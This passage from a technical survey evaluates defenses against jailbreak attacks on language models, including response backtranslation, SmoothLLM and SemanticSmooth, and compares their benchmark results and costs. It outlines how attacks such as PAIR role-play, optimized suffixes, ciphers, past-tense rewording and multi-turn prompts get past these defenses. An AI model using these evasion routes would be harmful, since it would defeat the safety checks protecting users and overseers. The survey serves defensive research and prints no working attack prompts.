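Decoding added 18.58 percentage points to the original guard but only 0.42 to the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned guard evidently recognized most encoded attacks without decoding them. It may have learned to react to the encoding itself. If so, it could also flag harmless encoded text and miss unfamiliar codes. An operator who can fine-tune a guard on the expected attacks may therefore gain little from a fixed set of decoders. A language model that can work out new codes might add more, but this experiment didn't test one.

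*IntentionReasoner* (2025) describes a guard model that reasons about the user's intention and then either refuses or rewrites the request into a harmless form. The aim is to answer borderline prompts that a stricter guard would refuse. Canonicalization, by contrast, has to keep the harmful part so that a safety check can find it. A rewriter that removes the harmful part therefore belongs in a design where the target model receives only the rewritten prompt.

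*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, a system that extracts the user's intention without asking a model to write it down. SENTINEL pauses at intervals while the target model is answering and compares short stretches of the prompt with short stretches of the partial answer. It keeps the words whose meanings match most closely, on the assumption that the answer follows the user's real aim. It then measures how closely the target model's internal activity on those words resembles its activity on harmful requests. If the average score exceeds a threshold, SENTINEL stops the answer and adds a refusal.

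On HarmBench, attack success stayed below 5% on Mistral 7B and close to 3% on Llama 3 8B. The team set the threshold so that about 97.5% of harmless prompts would fall below it, but checking repeatedly during a long answer could produce more false alarms than checking once. The method also needs access to the target model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

SENTINEL could catch some details that a summary loses. In the cooking example, the rewriter dropped the third item on the shopping list, peanut butter, before the assistant wrote the real recipe. Once the recipe mentions peanut butter, it matches the item on the list, and that match is a basis for keeping the item.

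## Guessing the request from the model's answer

Response backtranslation infers the request from the model's answer instead of the prompt, because a finished answer can reveal a detail that a summary of the prompt leaves out. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* and tested it on models that are now several generations old.

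### From the answer back to the request

The defense has five steps:

1. The target model answers the user's prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal and the process ends.
2. A second model, the inferring model, receives the answer without the prompt and guesses the request behind it.
3. A filter estimates whether the guess fits the answer. If it doesn't, the user gets the answer and the process ends.
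4. The target model responds to the inferred request.
5. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer from step 1.

In the cooking example, the target model would write a recipe for peanut noodle sauce in step 1. The inferring model might then guess that the request was "Give me a recipe for noodles with peanut sauce." An assistant that follows its rule against peanuts would refuse this request, and the user would never see the recipe.

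If several requests could have led to the same answer, the inferring model has to give the most harmful one. The refusal always has the same wording, so an attacker learns as little as possible from it.

This is a checking design, because the defense uses the inferred request only to decide whether to refuse. The safety check relies on the target model's own refusal training. Wang and colleagues preferred this to asking the model whether its answer was harmful, a separate task that the model may do badly.

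### Why an answer is harder to disguise

An attacker writes every word of the prompt but can influence the answer only through the target model. To be useful to the attacker, the answer usually has to state the harmful information in a form that a person can follow. When a request is in Base64 or Welsh, the target model can still answer in plain English, which removes the disguise.

The inferring model therefore only has to interpret the answer, not decode every disguised prompt that the target model can decode. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna-13B as inferring models, with Vicuna-13B as the target. With each inferring model, the defense success rate was between 92% and 98% against each of three attacks. They concluded that a small, cheap model would be enough, although none of the three was much weaker than the target.

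An attacker can still try to shape the answer by asking for it in code or inside a story, or by asking for extra sentences that would mislead the model that infers the request. But the same prompt has to get past the target model's refusal training, and the answer has to remain useful.

### Where paraphrasing keeps the disguise

The team compared the method with paraphrasing, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite the prompts. These are the defense success rates on Vicuna-13B:

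| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing | Response backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8% | 84% | 98% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| PAIR, without access to the defense | 8% | 80% | 94% |
| PAIR, with access to the defended system | 8% | 4% | 56% |

Paraphrasing worked well against GCG, whose optimized suffixes rarely work after rewording, but badly against AutoDAN, which wraps the request in a long, readable role-play.

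In a published example of a PAIR attack on GPT-3.5, the prompt cast the model as a character planning a crime and told it how to begin its reply. The paraphraser polished the English but kept everything else, including the character and the opening words, and GPT-3.5 complied. The paraphrase was correct, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve the prompt's meaning and the fictional frame was part of that meaning.

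The inferring model received only the resulting plan and reduced it to a five-word request for theft. This request left out the kind of victim the attacker had in mind, but what remained was enough for GPT-3.5 to refuse.

In the hardest test, shown in the last row of the table, PAIR could revise its prompts based on the whole defended system's responses, with up to three rounds in each of 20 parallel conversations. Paraphrasing gave Vicuna no measurable protection in this test. It didn't help Llama 2 either, where the defense success rate was 54% with paraphrasing and 64% without any defense. On GPT-3.5, it raised the rate from 36% to 64%. An attacker who gets feedback can keep trying different stories until one still works after paraphrasing.

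Response backtranslation did better, stopping 94% of the 50 requests on Llama 2 and 76% on GPT-3.5, but only 56% on Vicuna. The team attributes the Vicuna result partly to the model's weak safety training, which also weakens the check in step 4.

Adding one example of a refused request to the prompt is a much simpler defense, and it sometimes did better than response backtranslation. On GPT-3.5, it stopped 98% of PAIR attacks prepared without access to the defense, compared with 88% for backtranslation. But on Vicuna it stopped only 22% of AutoDAN attacks and 12% of PAIR attacks prepared with access to the defense, so its success depended much more on the target model.

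### Fifty requests and a lenient judge

Each percentage in these tests comes from 50 harmful requests, so one request changes the result by two percentage points. The gap between the two defenses is 33 requests for AutoDAN but only seven each for GCG and the first PAIR test. The 56% has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

The paper also reports two different results for what appears to be the same setup. With Vicuna as both the target and the inferring model, response backtranslation stopped 96% of AutoDAN attacks in the main comparison and 92% in the comparison of inferring models, so differences of a few points don't merit much attention.

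GPT-4 rated each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 10, and the team counted any score below 10 as a successful defense. An answer that scored 9 could still have been seriously harmful, so all the success rates may be too high.

This rule probably favors paraphrasing. A paraphrased prompt produces a new answer, which may be slightly less harmful and score 9 instead of 10. Response backtranslation either blocks the original answer or returns it unchanged, so against attacks prepared in advance, it can only improve on the undefended model by refusing.

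For PAP, the persuasion attack, the team used a stricter judge that counted any score above 1 out of 5 as a successful attack. On GPT-3.5, the defense success rate was 8% with no defense, 38% with paraphrasing and 70% with response backtranslation. Because the attack and the judge both changed, these figures don't show how much the stricter rule would lower the other results.

### When the guess doesn't fit the answer

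A wrong guess can block a harmless prompt. For example, if a user asks how to clean an oven and the inferring model guesses a request about making dangerous chemicals, the target model refuses the guessed request, and the user gets a refusal instead of advice.

The filter in step 3 tries to prevent this by computing how probable the answer is, given the inferred request. For an answer with tokens O₁, O₂ and so on, and an inferred request S′, the score is

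l = (1/N) × the sum of log P(Oᵢ | S′, all earlier tokens of the answer), for i from 1 to N.

P is the probability that the target model assigns to each token. The score is the log perplexity from the earlier filter with its sign reversed and the inferred request added as context. Wang and colleagues used the first 150 tokens and a threshold of −2.0, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 14%. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system ignores the guess and returns the answer.

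For example, suppose an answer has four tokens. A good guess at the request might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, for a score of −1.38, which passes. A bad guess might give them 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.02, for a score of −2.60, which fails.

Averaging over many tokens also helps the filter keep correct guesses. If the inferred request is plainly harmful, a well-trained model would almost always start with a refusal, so the first token of a harmful answer is very improbable. If that token's log probability were −15, it would lower the score by only 0.1 when averaged over 150 tokens, but by 3 over five tokens, enough to make the filter discard a correct guess.

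The filter is less likely to catch a guess that has the right subject but the wrong motive. If someone locked out of their home asks how to get in, the inferring model might guess a request about burglary. Much of the advice would be the same in either case, so the answer could still fit the guessed request.

Attackers could also exploit the filter, because it lets an answer through whenever no guessed request fits. A harmful answer in a strange enough format could have a low probability given any ordinary request. The filter also needs the target model's token probabilities, so the team used it only with open models, though a company could run it on its own closed model.

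### What harmless prompts lose

To measure the effect on ordinary use, the team ran 80 harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a standard test of chat models, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10.

| Target model | No defense | Paraphrasing | Response backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 8.43 | 8.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.36 | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.80 | 6.69 | 6.34 |

On Vicuna, response backtranslation stopped 94% of PAIR attacks with or without the filter, but the filter raised the quality score from 6.11 to 6.34. Raising the filter's threshold to −1.0, which discards more guesses, improved the quality score slightly to 6.40 but reduced the share of attacks stopped to 90%.

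Paraphrasing can make many answers slightly worse, whereas response backtranslation leaves most answers unchanged and replaces a few with refusals. Average scores don't show this difference. If a refusal scores 1 and the other answers still average 6.80, a drop to 6.34 means the system refused about 8% of the harmless prompts, or roughly six of the 80.

Some of these refusals may come from how the system detects refusals rather than from bad guesses. In steps 1 and 4, it searches for phrases from a fixed list, which includes "illegal", "unethical", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". As published, the rule would block an explanation of why a parking space is illegal, or a draft email that opens with "Hello!".

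*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, tested a judge that looks for nearly the same phrases at the start of an answer. Its agreement with language-model judges was between 0.07 and 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This fits Mazeika and colleagues' criticism of word matching.

Response backtranslation also takes time, raising the average for a harmless prompt from 41.56 to 86.91 seconds with Vicuna on a single graphics processor. Much of the added time is spent generating the response to the inferred request, but the system needs only enough of that response to recognize a refusal. Stopping after 20 tokens reduced the average to 49.86 seconds, about 20% more than with no defense. The defense's success rate against GCG fell from 98% to 96%, a difference of one request.

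Even with early stopping, the user waits longer for the first word. Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it, but this system has to finish the answer, guess the request and test the guess before it can show anything.

### Encoded answers and missing refusals

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on attacks that use ciphers. If the target model replies in cipher, the inferring model may be unable to identify what the answer is about.

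The team also warns that the defense may not work on a model without refusal training and can fail when the guessed request doesn't reveal the harmful intent.

The tests left out an important kind of adaptive attack, a search designed for the whole defended system. They used GCG and AutoDAN prompts optimized against the undefended model, because both methods rely on the probability of a chosen answer, which is hard to define for a system with several stages. The low success rates of these prompts therefore do not show that such a search would fail. Attackers of image defenses faced a similar obstacle and found approximations that worked well enough.

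### Weaker results on newer models

The method's name can make later results ambiguous. Shen and colleagues include it among 12 defenses and cite the original paper, but describe it as translating content across languages. That description better fits round-trip translation, so it is unclear which defense they implemented.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, provide a clearer replication. They started from the original code, used each target model as its own inferring model, and applied seven attacks to 520 harmful requests. The average defense success rate, as judged by Llama Guard 3, rose from 31.0% to 85.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 75.1% on Mistral 7B.

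Mistral's results suggest that the method can do more than restore a model's existing refusals. Without a defense, Mistral gave safe answers to only 44.4% of plain harmful requests, but response backtranslation raised this to 91.3%. One possible reason is that the inferring model looks for the most harmful interpretation, which may be more blatant than the original request. Another is the phrase list, which blocks any harmful answer that mentions that the activity is illegal. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

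A smaller test on other models was less encouraging. The table gives defense success rates without and with response backtranslation. AutoDAN-Turbo is a later attack that builds a library of strategies. ReNeLLM hides requests inside tasks such as completing a table, and DRA disguises a request and gets the model to reconstruct it.

| Target model | AutoDAN-Turbo | ReNeLLM | DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
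| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% → 85% | 44% → 53% | 8% → 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40% → 86% | 15% → 78% | 8% → 25% |
| GLM-4 9B | 13% → 80% | 28% → 43% | 18% → 51% |

The weak results on Llama 3.1 are surprising because the model had extensive refusal training. The phrase list may be part of the explanation. It includes "I can't provide" and "I can't assist" but not "I can't help" or "I can't fulfill", so the system could count a newer model's refusal as an answer. If so, a better refusal detector would fix much of the problem. Alternatively, an answer to a DRA prompt may begin by reassembling the disguised request. Its first tokens could then be improbable given any plain guess, and the filter would let the answer through. Zhao and colleagues tested neither explanation.

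The team also counted refusals of XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game. The count was 15 for Llama 3.1, 37 for Qwen2.5, 40 for Qwen3, 45 for GLM-4 and 57 for Mistral. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so if the team used all of them, the false positive rates ranged from 6% to 23%. Llama's low count is consistent with the system missing some of Llama's refusals.

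Response backtranslation reduced math accuracy less than round-trip translation did. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5's accuracy stayed at 0.81 and Mistral's fell from 0.49 to 0.44. The defense made Qwen2.5 take 2.19 times as long to respond, close to the slowdown in the original tests without early stopping.

The replication also leaves it unclear whether the system needs to guess the request at all. Asking the target model directly whether its answer was harmful had worked badly in the 2024 tests. Vicuna and Llama 2 rated most harmless answers as harmful, so Wang and colleagues had to set the threshold for refusal at the maximum score, and the check then stopped only 12% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna. In the newer tests, a similar self-check had an average success rate of 80.1% on Qwen2.5, compared with 85.5% for response backtranslation, but on Mistral the self-check averaged 93.6% and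 response backtranslation 75.1%. The self-check also took only 1.30 times as long as using no defense. Zhao and colleagues were promoting their own rival defense, but that gave them no obvious reason to favor either of these older methods over the other.

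## Voting over several rewritten copies

Most of the defenses described so far depend on a single rewrite or guess, so one bad result can let a harmful prompt through or block a harmless one. Smoothing tries to reduce this risk by making several altered copies of the prompt and taking a vote over the results. The idea comes from image recognition, where a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and the most common label is used.

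### How the vote works

A smoothing defense has five steps:

1. The system makes N altered copies of the prompt.
2. The target model answers each copy.
3. A judge labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance.
4. The majority label decides whether the system refuses.
5. The user receives an answer picked at random from the majority side.

This is a replacing design, because the target model answers only the altered copies.

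Suppose the target model refuses 70% of the copies of a harmful prompt, independently of one another. A single copy then has a 70% chance of stopping the prompt. With five copies, the chance of at least three refusals is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

A majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If the model refuses only 40% of the rewritten copies, voting over five copies lowers the chance of stopping the prompt to about 32%.

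Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition. If α is the chance that the model refuses one copy, the vote stops the prompt with a probability of at least 1 − ε when

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

For ten copies and a 95% chance of success, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89. The team calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation gives a minimum of only about 0.70 if a tie counts as a refusal.

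These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, and α varies between prompts. A role-play that survives one paraphrase will probably survive the next, because both preserve its meaning. Suppose half of the harmful prompts have fragile disguises and the model refuses every copy of them. The other half are role-plays, and the model refuses 40% of their copies. Using a single copy of each prompt would stop 70% of the harmful prompts on average. A vote over five copies would stop all of the prompts with fragile disguises but only 32% of the role-plays, or 66% overall. With many more copies, the overall rate would fall towards 50%.

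### Random character changes

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023), the first defense of this kind, alters each copy by inserting random characters or overwriting existing ones. For some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters in an optimized suffix cut GCG's success rate to below 1%. The complete defense also cut the rate to below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2 when it overwrote scattered characters and used more than six copies.

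SmoothLLM has no way to locate an adversarial suffix, so it changes characters throughout the prompt, including the user's own words. If it overwrites 10% of characters, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. Even at 5%, with 20 copies, Vicuna's accuracy on the harmless prompts of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Misspellings disrupt fluent jailbreaks less than they disrupt suffixes, because a story is still understandable with some words misspelled. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes fluent jailbreaks.

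Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that can answer the original prompt, which removed the performance loss on one test of harmless instructions. As printed, its rule returns that answer whenever at least one copy gets a safe response, which would give attackers an answer to their original prompt with the suffix intact. The good results the paper reports against attacks make more sense if the rule instead returns the answer only when the model has refused none of the copies.

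### SemanticSmooth and its policy

SemanticSmooth replaces random noise with rewrites that are meant to preserve meaning. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, use seven:

- correcting spelling and grammar
- putting all verbs in the past tense
- replacing verbs and nouns with synonyms
- translating the prompt into French
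- summarizing it
- paraphrasing it
- reformatting it in markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists

The target model writes the copies itself, and its random sampling makes repeated rewrites differ. The model answers in English even when the copy is in French.

A small neural network, the policy, assigns a probability to each of the seven rewrites based on the prompt, and the system draws ten rewrites accordingly. Training adjusts the policy to maximize

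average of −J over attacks + average of C over harmless prompts.

J is 1 if the model complies with the rewritten attack and −1 if it refuses. C is 1 if the model answers the rewritten harmless prompt correctly and −1 otherwise. The reward scores one rewrite at a time rather than the outcome of the vote, so training takes less compute.

An invented example with two rewrites shows what the policy learns. With summarizing, 90% of attacks are stopped, but only 50% of harmless prompts still get correct answers. With spelling correction, 50% of attacks are stopped and 80% of harmless prompts still get correct answers. Always summarizing earns (0.9 − 0.1) + (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and always correcting spelling earns (0.5 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6. A policy that summarized every attack and corrected the spelling of every harmless prompt would earn 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

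The policy has to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts to earn the higher reward, so it works partly as an attack detector. In the preprint by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), the policy learned to make this distinction, favoring summaries and markdown for attacks, and spelling correction and the past tense for harmless prompts.

### Results on attacks and ordinary prompts

The table gives attack success rates without the defense and with the learned policy. PromptRS refines a jailbreak by random search. The StrongREJECT prompts are 50 handwritten jailbreaks published with the scorer that Broomfield and colleagues used.

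| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.3% → 4.0% | 91.3% → 1.3% | 53.3% → 4.0% |
| PAIR | 93.7% → 22.0% | 83.3% → 27.3% | 76.0% → 6.7% |
| PromptRS | 94.7% → 28.7% | 63.3% → 2.0% | 85.3% → 5.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.7% → 8.0% | 12.6% → 1.3% | 10.7% → 3.3% |
| DAN | 42.7% → 10.0% | 15.3% → 2.7% | 15.3% → 7.3% |

The policy's training data included other GCG and PAIR prompts, but none from the last three attacks, so the defense also works on some attacks it was not trained on.

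Performance on harmless prompts fell less than it did with SmoothLLM. InstFollow measures whether a model follows exact requirements, such as writing only in lower case, and OpenBookQA is a set of science questions.

| Test | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstFollow | 46.8 → 44.2 | 44.7 → 31.1 | 64.3 → 59.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 86.9 → 84.4 | 90.4 → 81.9 | 94.8 → 87.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 76.4 → 74.8 | 69.0 → 61.2 | 86.4 → 82.5 |
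| PIQA | 68.4 → 67.4 | 54.2 → 50.4 | 81.2 → 78.5 |

SmoothLLM with overwritten characters reduced Vicuna's InstFollow score to 18.7. With SemanticSmooth, the largest loss was a 30% relative drop in Llama 2's InstFollow score. Ji and colleagues attribute Llama 2's larger losses to its difficulty following the rewriting instructions.

In the adaptive tests, PAIR and PromptRS attacked the defended system directly:

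| Target model | PAIR | PromptRS |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 74.7% → 36.0% | 94.0% → 22.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.3% → 2.7% | 32.7% → 7.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3% → 22.0% | 85.3% → 10.7% |

The undefended rates differ from those in the first table, especially for PAIR on Llama 2, so the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. On Vicuna, though, PAIR kept about half of its original success rate, compared with about a quarter when its prompts were prepared in advance.

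In Ji and colleagues' own figures, Erase-and-Check had a lower attack success rate than their defense in all six adaptive tests, although they write that theirs was the best against adaptive PromptRS on Vicuna and Llama 2. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and asks the model whether any shortened version is harmful. It over-refuses, flagging 20.4% of harmless AlpacaEval prompts on Vicuna and 27.3% on Llama 2. Ji and colleagues did not run an adaptive GCG attack, because their defense has no gradient to follow. Robey and colleagues had worked around this by attacking an approximation of SmoothLLM, but their attack was no stronger than ordinary GCG.

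SemanticSmooth needs 30 model calls per prompt: ten rewrites, ten answers and ten judgments. On one graphics processor, it raised the average time for a GCG prompt from 0.71 to 51.38 seconds, while SmoothLLM took about 7.8 seconds. On four processors, SemanticSmooth took 3.41 seconds. That is about 15 times faster with only four times as many processors, so the second setup probably also processed the copies in batches.

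### What the extra copies add

The experiments with a single type of rewrite help separate the effect of voting from the effect of rewriting. This table shows the unweighted average success rate of the five attacks, along with Vicuna's AlpacaEval score. Every rewrite in the table uses ten copies and a vote.

| Rewrite | Vicuna-13B | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | AlpacaEval (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
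| None | 73.0% | 53.2% | 48.1% | 86.9 |
| Spelling | 39.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% | 81.9 |
| Past tense | 34.5% | 22.5% | 17.9% | 79.9 |
| Synonyms | 31.6% | 20.7% | 16.9% | 74.5 |
| French | 28.3% | 24.3% | 17.2% | 65.7 |
| Paraphrase | 32.9% | 16.4% | 18.3% | 76.0 |
| Markdown | 20.3% | 12.9% | 9.2% | 60.1 |
| Summary | 17.7% | 8.4% | 7.4% | 63.1 |
| All seven, equal chance | 29.5% | 16.9% | 14.9% | 68.2 |
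| All seven, learned policy | 14.5% | 6.9% | 5.3% | 84.4 |

The choice of rewrite matters a great deal, but the number of copies seems to matter little. Ji and colleagues also tested a single paraphrase with no vote. On GPT-3.5, the average attack success rate was 18.7% with one paraphrase and 18.3% with ten, and the same model wrote the paraphrases in both tests. A difference this small is what we would expect if the copies shared errors.

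*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested a summarize-only version of SemanticSmooth against encoded requests to models that read both text and images. A suite of attacks still succeeded 81% of the time with five rewritten copies and 83% with ten.

An outside audit found still less protection. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested semantic smoothing with seven copies on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. Four of the models refused every prompt without a defense, so smoothing could not improve their results. On the other two, smoothing raised attack success from 24% to 32% for Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% for Granite 4.1. Increases of this size could be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. The models tended to refuse all the copies of a prompt or answer all of them, so voting made little difference.

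Pratap and colleagues also found that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%. A rise this large would rarely occur by chance in a single comparison, but this was the largest of 30. They did not adapt the attacks to the defenses or measure over-refusal, and they list no learned policy for semantic smoothing among their settings. That policy accounts for much of the protection Ji and colleagues measured, so Pratap and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of semantic smoothing.

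Lin and colleagues did include the policy when they compared SemanticSmooth with their own method. On Qwen2.5 7B, SemanticSmooth reduced PAIR's success rate from 32% to 14%, but AutoDAN-Turbo's only from 60% to 46%. Their method adds random errors to each copy before rewriting it, and the model answers the original prompt if most of the answers to the copies comply. It reduced PAIR's success rate to 10% and AutoDAN-Turbo's to 38%. When PAIR attacked the defended systems directly, it succeeded 16% of the time against SemanticSmooth and 12% against the newer method.

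### Rewriting into the past tense

One of the seven rewrites, which puts the prompt in the past tense, may work against the purpose of canonicalization. A change of tense can turn a refusal into an answer, so a past-tense copy may keep the prompt's meaning but be further from the canonical form than the original. The rewrite can also spoil ordinary instructions. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, "Write a detailed review" became "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request.

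The past tense was among the three weakest rewrites on all three models, and on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 it let through more GCG attacks than any other rewrite. This seems to confirm the concern, but Ji and colleagues' simpler explanation for the GCG result is that optimized suffixes contain few recognizable verbs, so changing the tense leaves most of the suffix in place.

PAIR offers a fairer test. Its prompts contain few spelling mistakes, so correcting the spelling leaves them almost unchanged and gives a baseline for the past tense. If the past tense made refusals less likely, more attacks should succeed after that rewrite than after spelling correction. Slightly fewer did:

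| Target model | Spelling | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.0% | 27.3% |

Spelling correction reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 93.7% to 56.7%, which is surprising because it changed very little. This may be because PAIR stops once a prompt has worked, and the same prompt may fail when the model answers it again. If so, part of the reduction for every rewrite comes from running the prompt a second time rather than from removing a disguise.

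The results therefore don't show that the past tense made these attacks more successful, but every harmful prompt tested was already a jailbreak. The larger risk is with a plain harmful request, which the target model would refuse as written but might answer once it is rewritten in the past tense. The policy's training data contained jailbreaks and harmless instructions, but no plain harmful requests. If the policy treated such a request as a harmless instruction, it would favor spelling correction and the past tense. An operator could test for this by running plain harmful requests through the defense, and could remove the past tense from the list if the defense made more of them succeed.

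## Independent comparisons and the cost to ordinary users

Most of the results so far come from a defense's inventors or from teams promoting a rival defense. Two large surveys tested some of the same defenses side by side, but neither included paraphrasing, round-trip translation, SemanticSmooth or the rewriting guardrail. The evidence on those methods therefore still comes mainly from interested parties.

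### SmoothLLM against nine attacks

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), a separate group from the inventors of response backtranslation, compared 13 guardrail configurations in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, including SmoothLLM, the defense that votes over copies of the prompt with random character changes. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

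The table shows attack success rates without and with SmoothLLM. TAP is related to PAIR but explores several lines of revision at once. The last two attacks spread a request over several turns of conversation.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online | 7.8% → 11.5% | 47.4% → 40.2% |
| GCG | 13.0% → 2.0% | 89.0% → 14.0% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% → 3.0% | 66.0% → 52.0% |
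| TAP | 13.0% → 14.0% | 53.0% → 84.0% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 49.0% → 50.0% | 82.0% → 51.0% |
| DrAttack | 10.0% → 15.0% | 78.0% → 41.0% |
| Requests in Bengali | 4.4% → 3.2% | 25.4% → 15.2% |
| ActorAttack | 22.7% → 89.3% | 23.8% → 87.7% |
| X-Teaming | 91.0% → 85.0% | 96.0% → 98.0% |

SmoothLLM defended against GCG as its inventors claimed. But on Llama 3, it raised the average success rate across all nine attacks from 23.7% to 30.3%, the worst result of any guardrail in the comparison.

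That ranking depends almost entirely on ActorAttack. Without it, the average on Llama 3 changes only from 23.8% to 23.0%, and the average on Vicuna falls from 67% to 49%. The ActorAttack figures may also contain a mistake. Wang, Ji and colleagues report both the share of attacks that get past a guardrail and the share that end in a harmful answer. For SmoothLLM, these numbers differ on almost every attack, but on ActorAttack they are identical for both models.

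It is also doubtful that SmoothLLM made Vicuna more vulnerable to TAP. TAP's success rate rose from 53% to 83% with a perplexity filter, even though the filter let every TAP prompt through. TAP writes new prompts on each run, so the increase must come from variation between runs. The 84% success rate with SmoothLLM could have the same cause.

SmoothLLM seems to help a weakly trained model somewhat and to do little for a better-trained one, except against optimized suffixes. It also had one of the higher false positive rates. Judging by the team's normalized scores, it refused roughly 11% of the prompts in OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

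### Newer models and harmless tasks

Hong and colleagues included three defenses that alter or reconstruct the prompt: SmoothLLM, response backtranslation and JailGuard. JailGuard makes several variants of a prompt, eight in this test, and flags the prompt if the target model's responses to them differ too much. The reasoning is that a jailbreak is fragile, so the model will refuse some variants and answer others.

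The team tested six hosted models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and five open models with roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests, with 16 attacks on the hosted models and 20 on the open ones. Attacks that revise their prompts received feedback from the defended system but were allowed few queries, with at most ten for LLM-Fuzzer, for example.

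They also ran four sets of harmless tasks. Two were multiple-choice tests, and the other two, FollowBench and IFEval, measure whether an answer obeys stated constraints such as length, format and wording. In the table, every column after attack success gives the change in percentage points on harmless prompts.

| Defense and models | Attack success | Multiple choice | FollowBench | IFEval | Refusals |
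|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, hosted | 26.5% → 22.8% | −2.8 | −5.9 | −9.7 | +0.4 |
| SmoothLLM, open | 37.9% → 30.5% | +1.4 | −13.0 | −13.9 | +3.1 |
| JailGuard, hosted | 26.6% → 16.5% | −18.2 | −30.8 | −12.4 | +26.4 |
| JailGuard, open | 37.9% → 17.5% | −11.0 | −21.0 | −19.2 | +34.4 |
| Response backtranslation, hosted | 26.5% → 4.6% | −78.5 | −51.9 | −60.0 | +2.6 |
| Response backtranslation, open | 37.9% → 10.3% | −58.7 | −47.6 | −39.2 | +4.2 |

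(The refusal figures cover only FollowBench and IFEval.)

SmoothLLM again gave little protection. On the open models it left multiple-choice accuracy intact but lowered scores on the tests of constraints by 13 to 14 points, a drop that an evaluation using only multiple-choice questions would have missed. A misspelled question usually still leads to the same answer, but changing one character can alter a required phrase or a word limit.

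JailGuard stopped more attacks but refused far more harmless prompts. This may be because it treats disagreement between answers as a warning, and two good answers to a request for a story can differ a lot.

Hong and colleagues also found that, without any jailbreak, SmoothLLM turned a safe response into a harmful one for 11.3% of the requests on the open models and 2.3% on the hosted ones. Without the defense, the open models had handled only about 64% of these requests safely, so SmoothLLM made roughly 18% of their safe responses harmful. This fits the earlier evidence on retokenization, where disturbing the input also seemed to make some models less likely to refuse.

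### A result that may describe another defense

In this comparison, response backtranslation appears to work very well against attacks but severely degrades answers for ordinary users. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 89.2% to 10.7% on the hosted models, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Earlier tests had found far smaller losses.

The likely explanation is that the system returned different answers in the comparison than it does in the original design. In the original design, the user gets the target model's first answer unless the model refuses the inferred request. The comparison's published settings mention an option to return the transformed response, presumably the answer to the inferred request. With that option, the system would replace the first answer instead of just checking it, which would severely degrade short answers.

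Suppose a user asks a question with four options and the target model answers "B". The inferring model receives only that letter. No model could recover the question from it, so the inferring model has to guess a request that could have produced that answer. If the target model then answers the guess, the user gets a reply about something else. Less is lost when a user asks for three bullet points without commas, because the inferring model can recover the subject, though it will probably leave out the formatting constraints.

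The refusal figures support this explanation. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by only 2.6 to 4.2 points on FollowBench and IFEval while scores fell by 39 to 60, so most failures were answers that missed what the user had asked for. The same loss of information probably helped against attacks, since an answer to a vaguer request is less likely to contain the harmful detail. Crediting the low attack success rates to the original design would therefore require another test.

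### Paraphrasing what an agent reads

Attackers can plant instructions in the web pages, e-mails, files and tool outputs that an agent reads. ClawGuard's checks address this attack, known as prompt injection, in which the user is honest and the attacker controls only the data.

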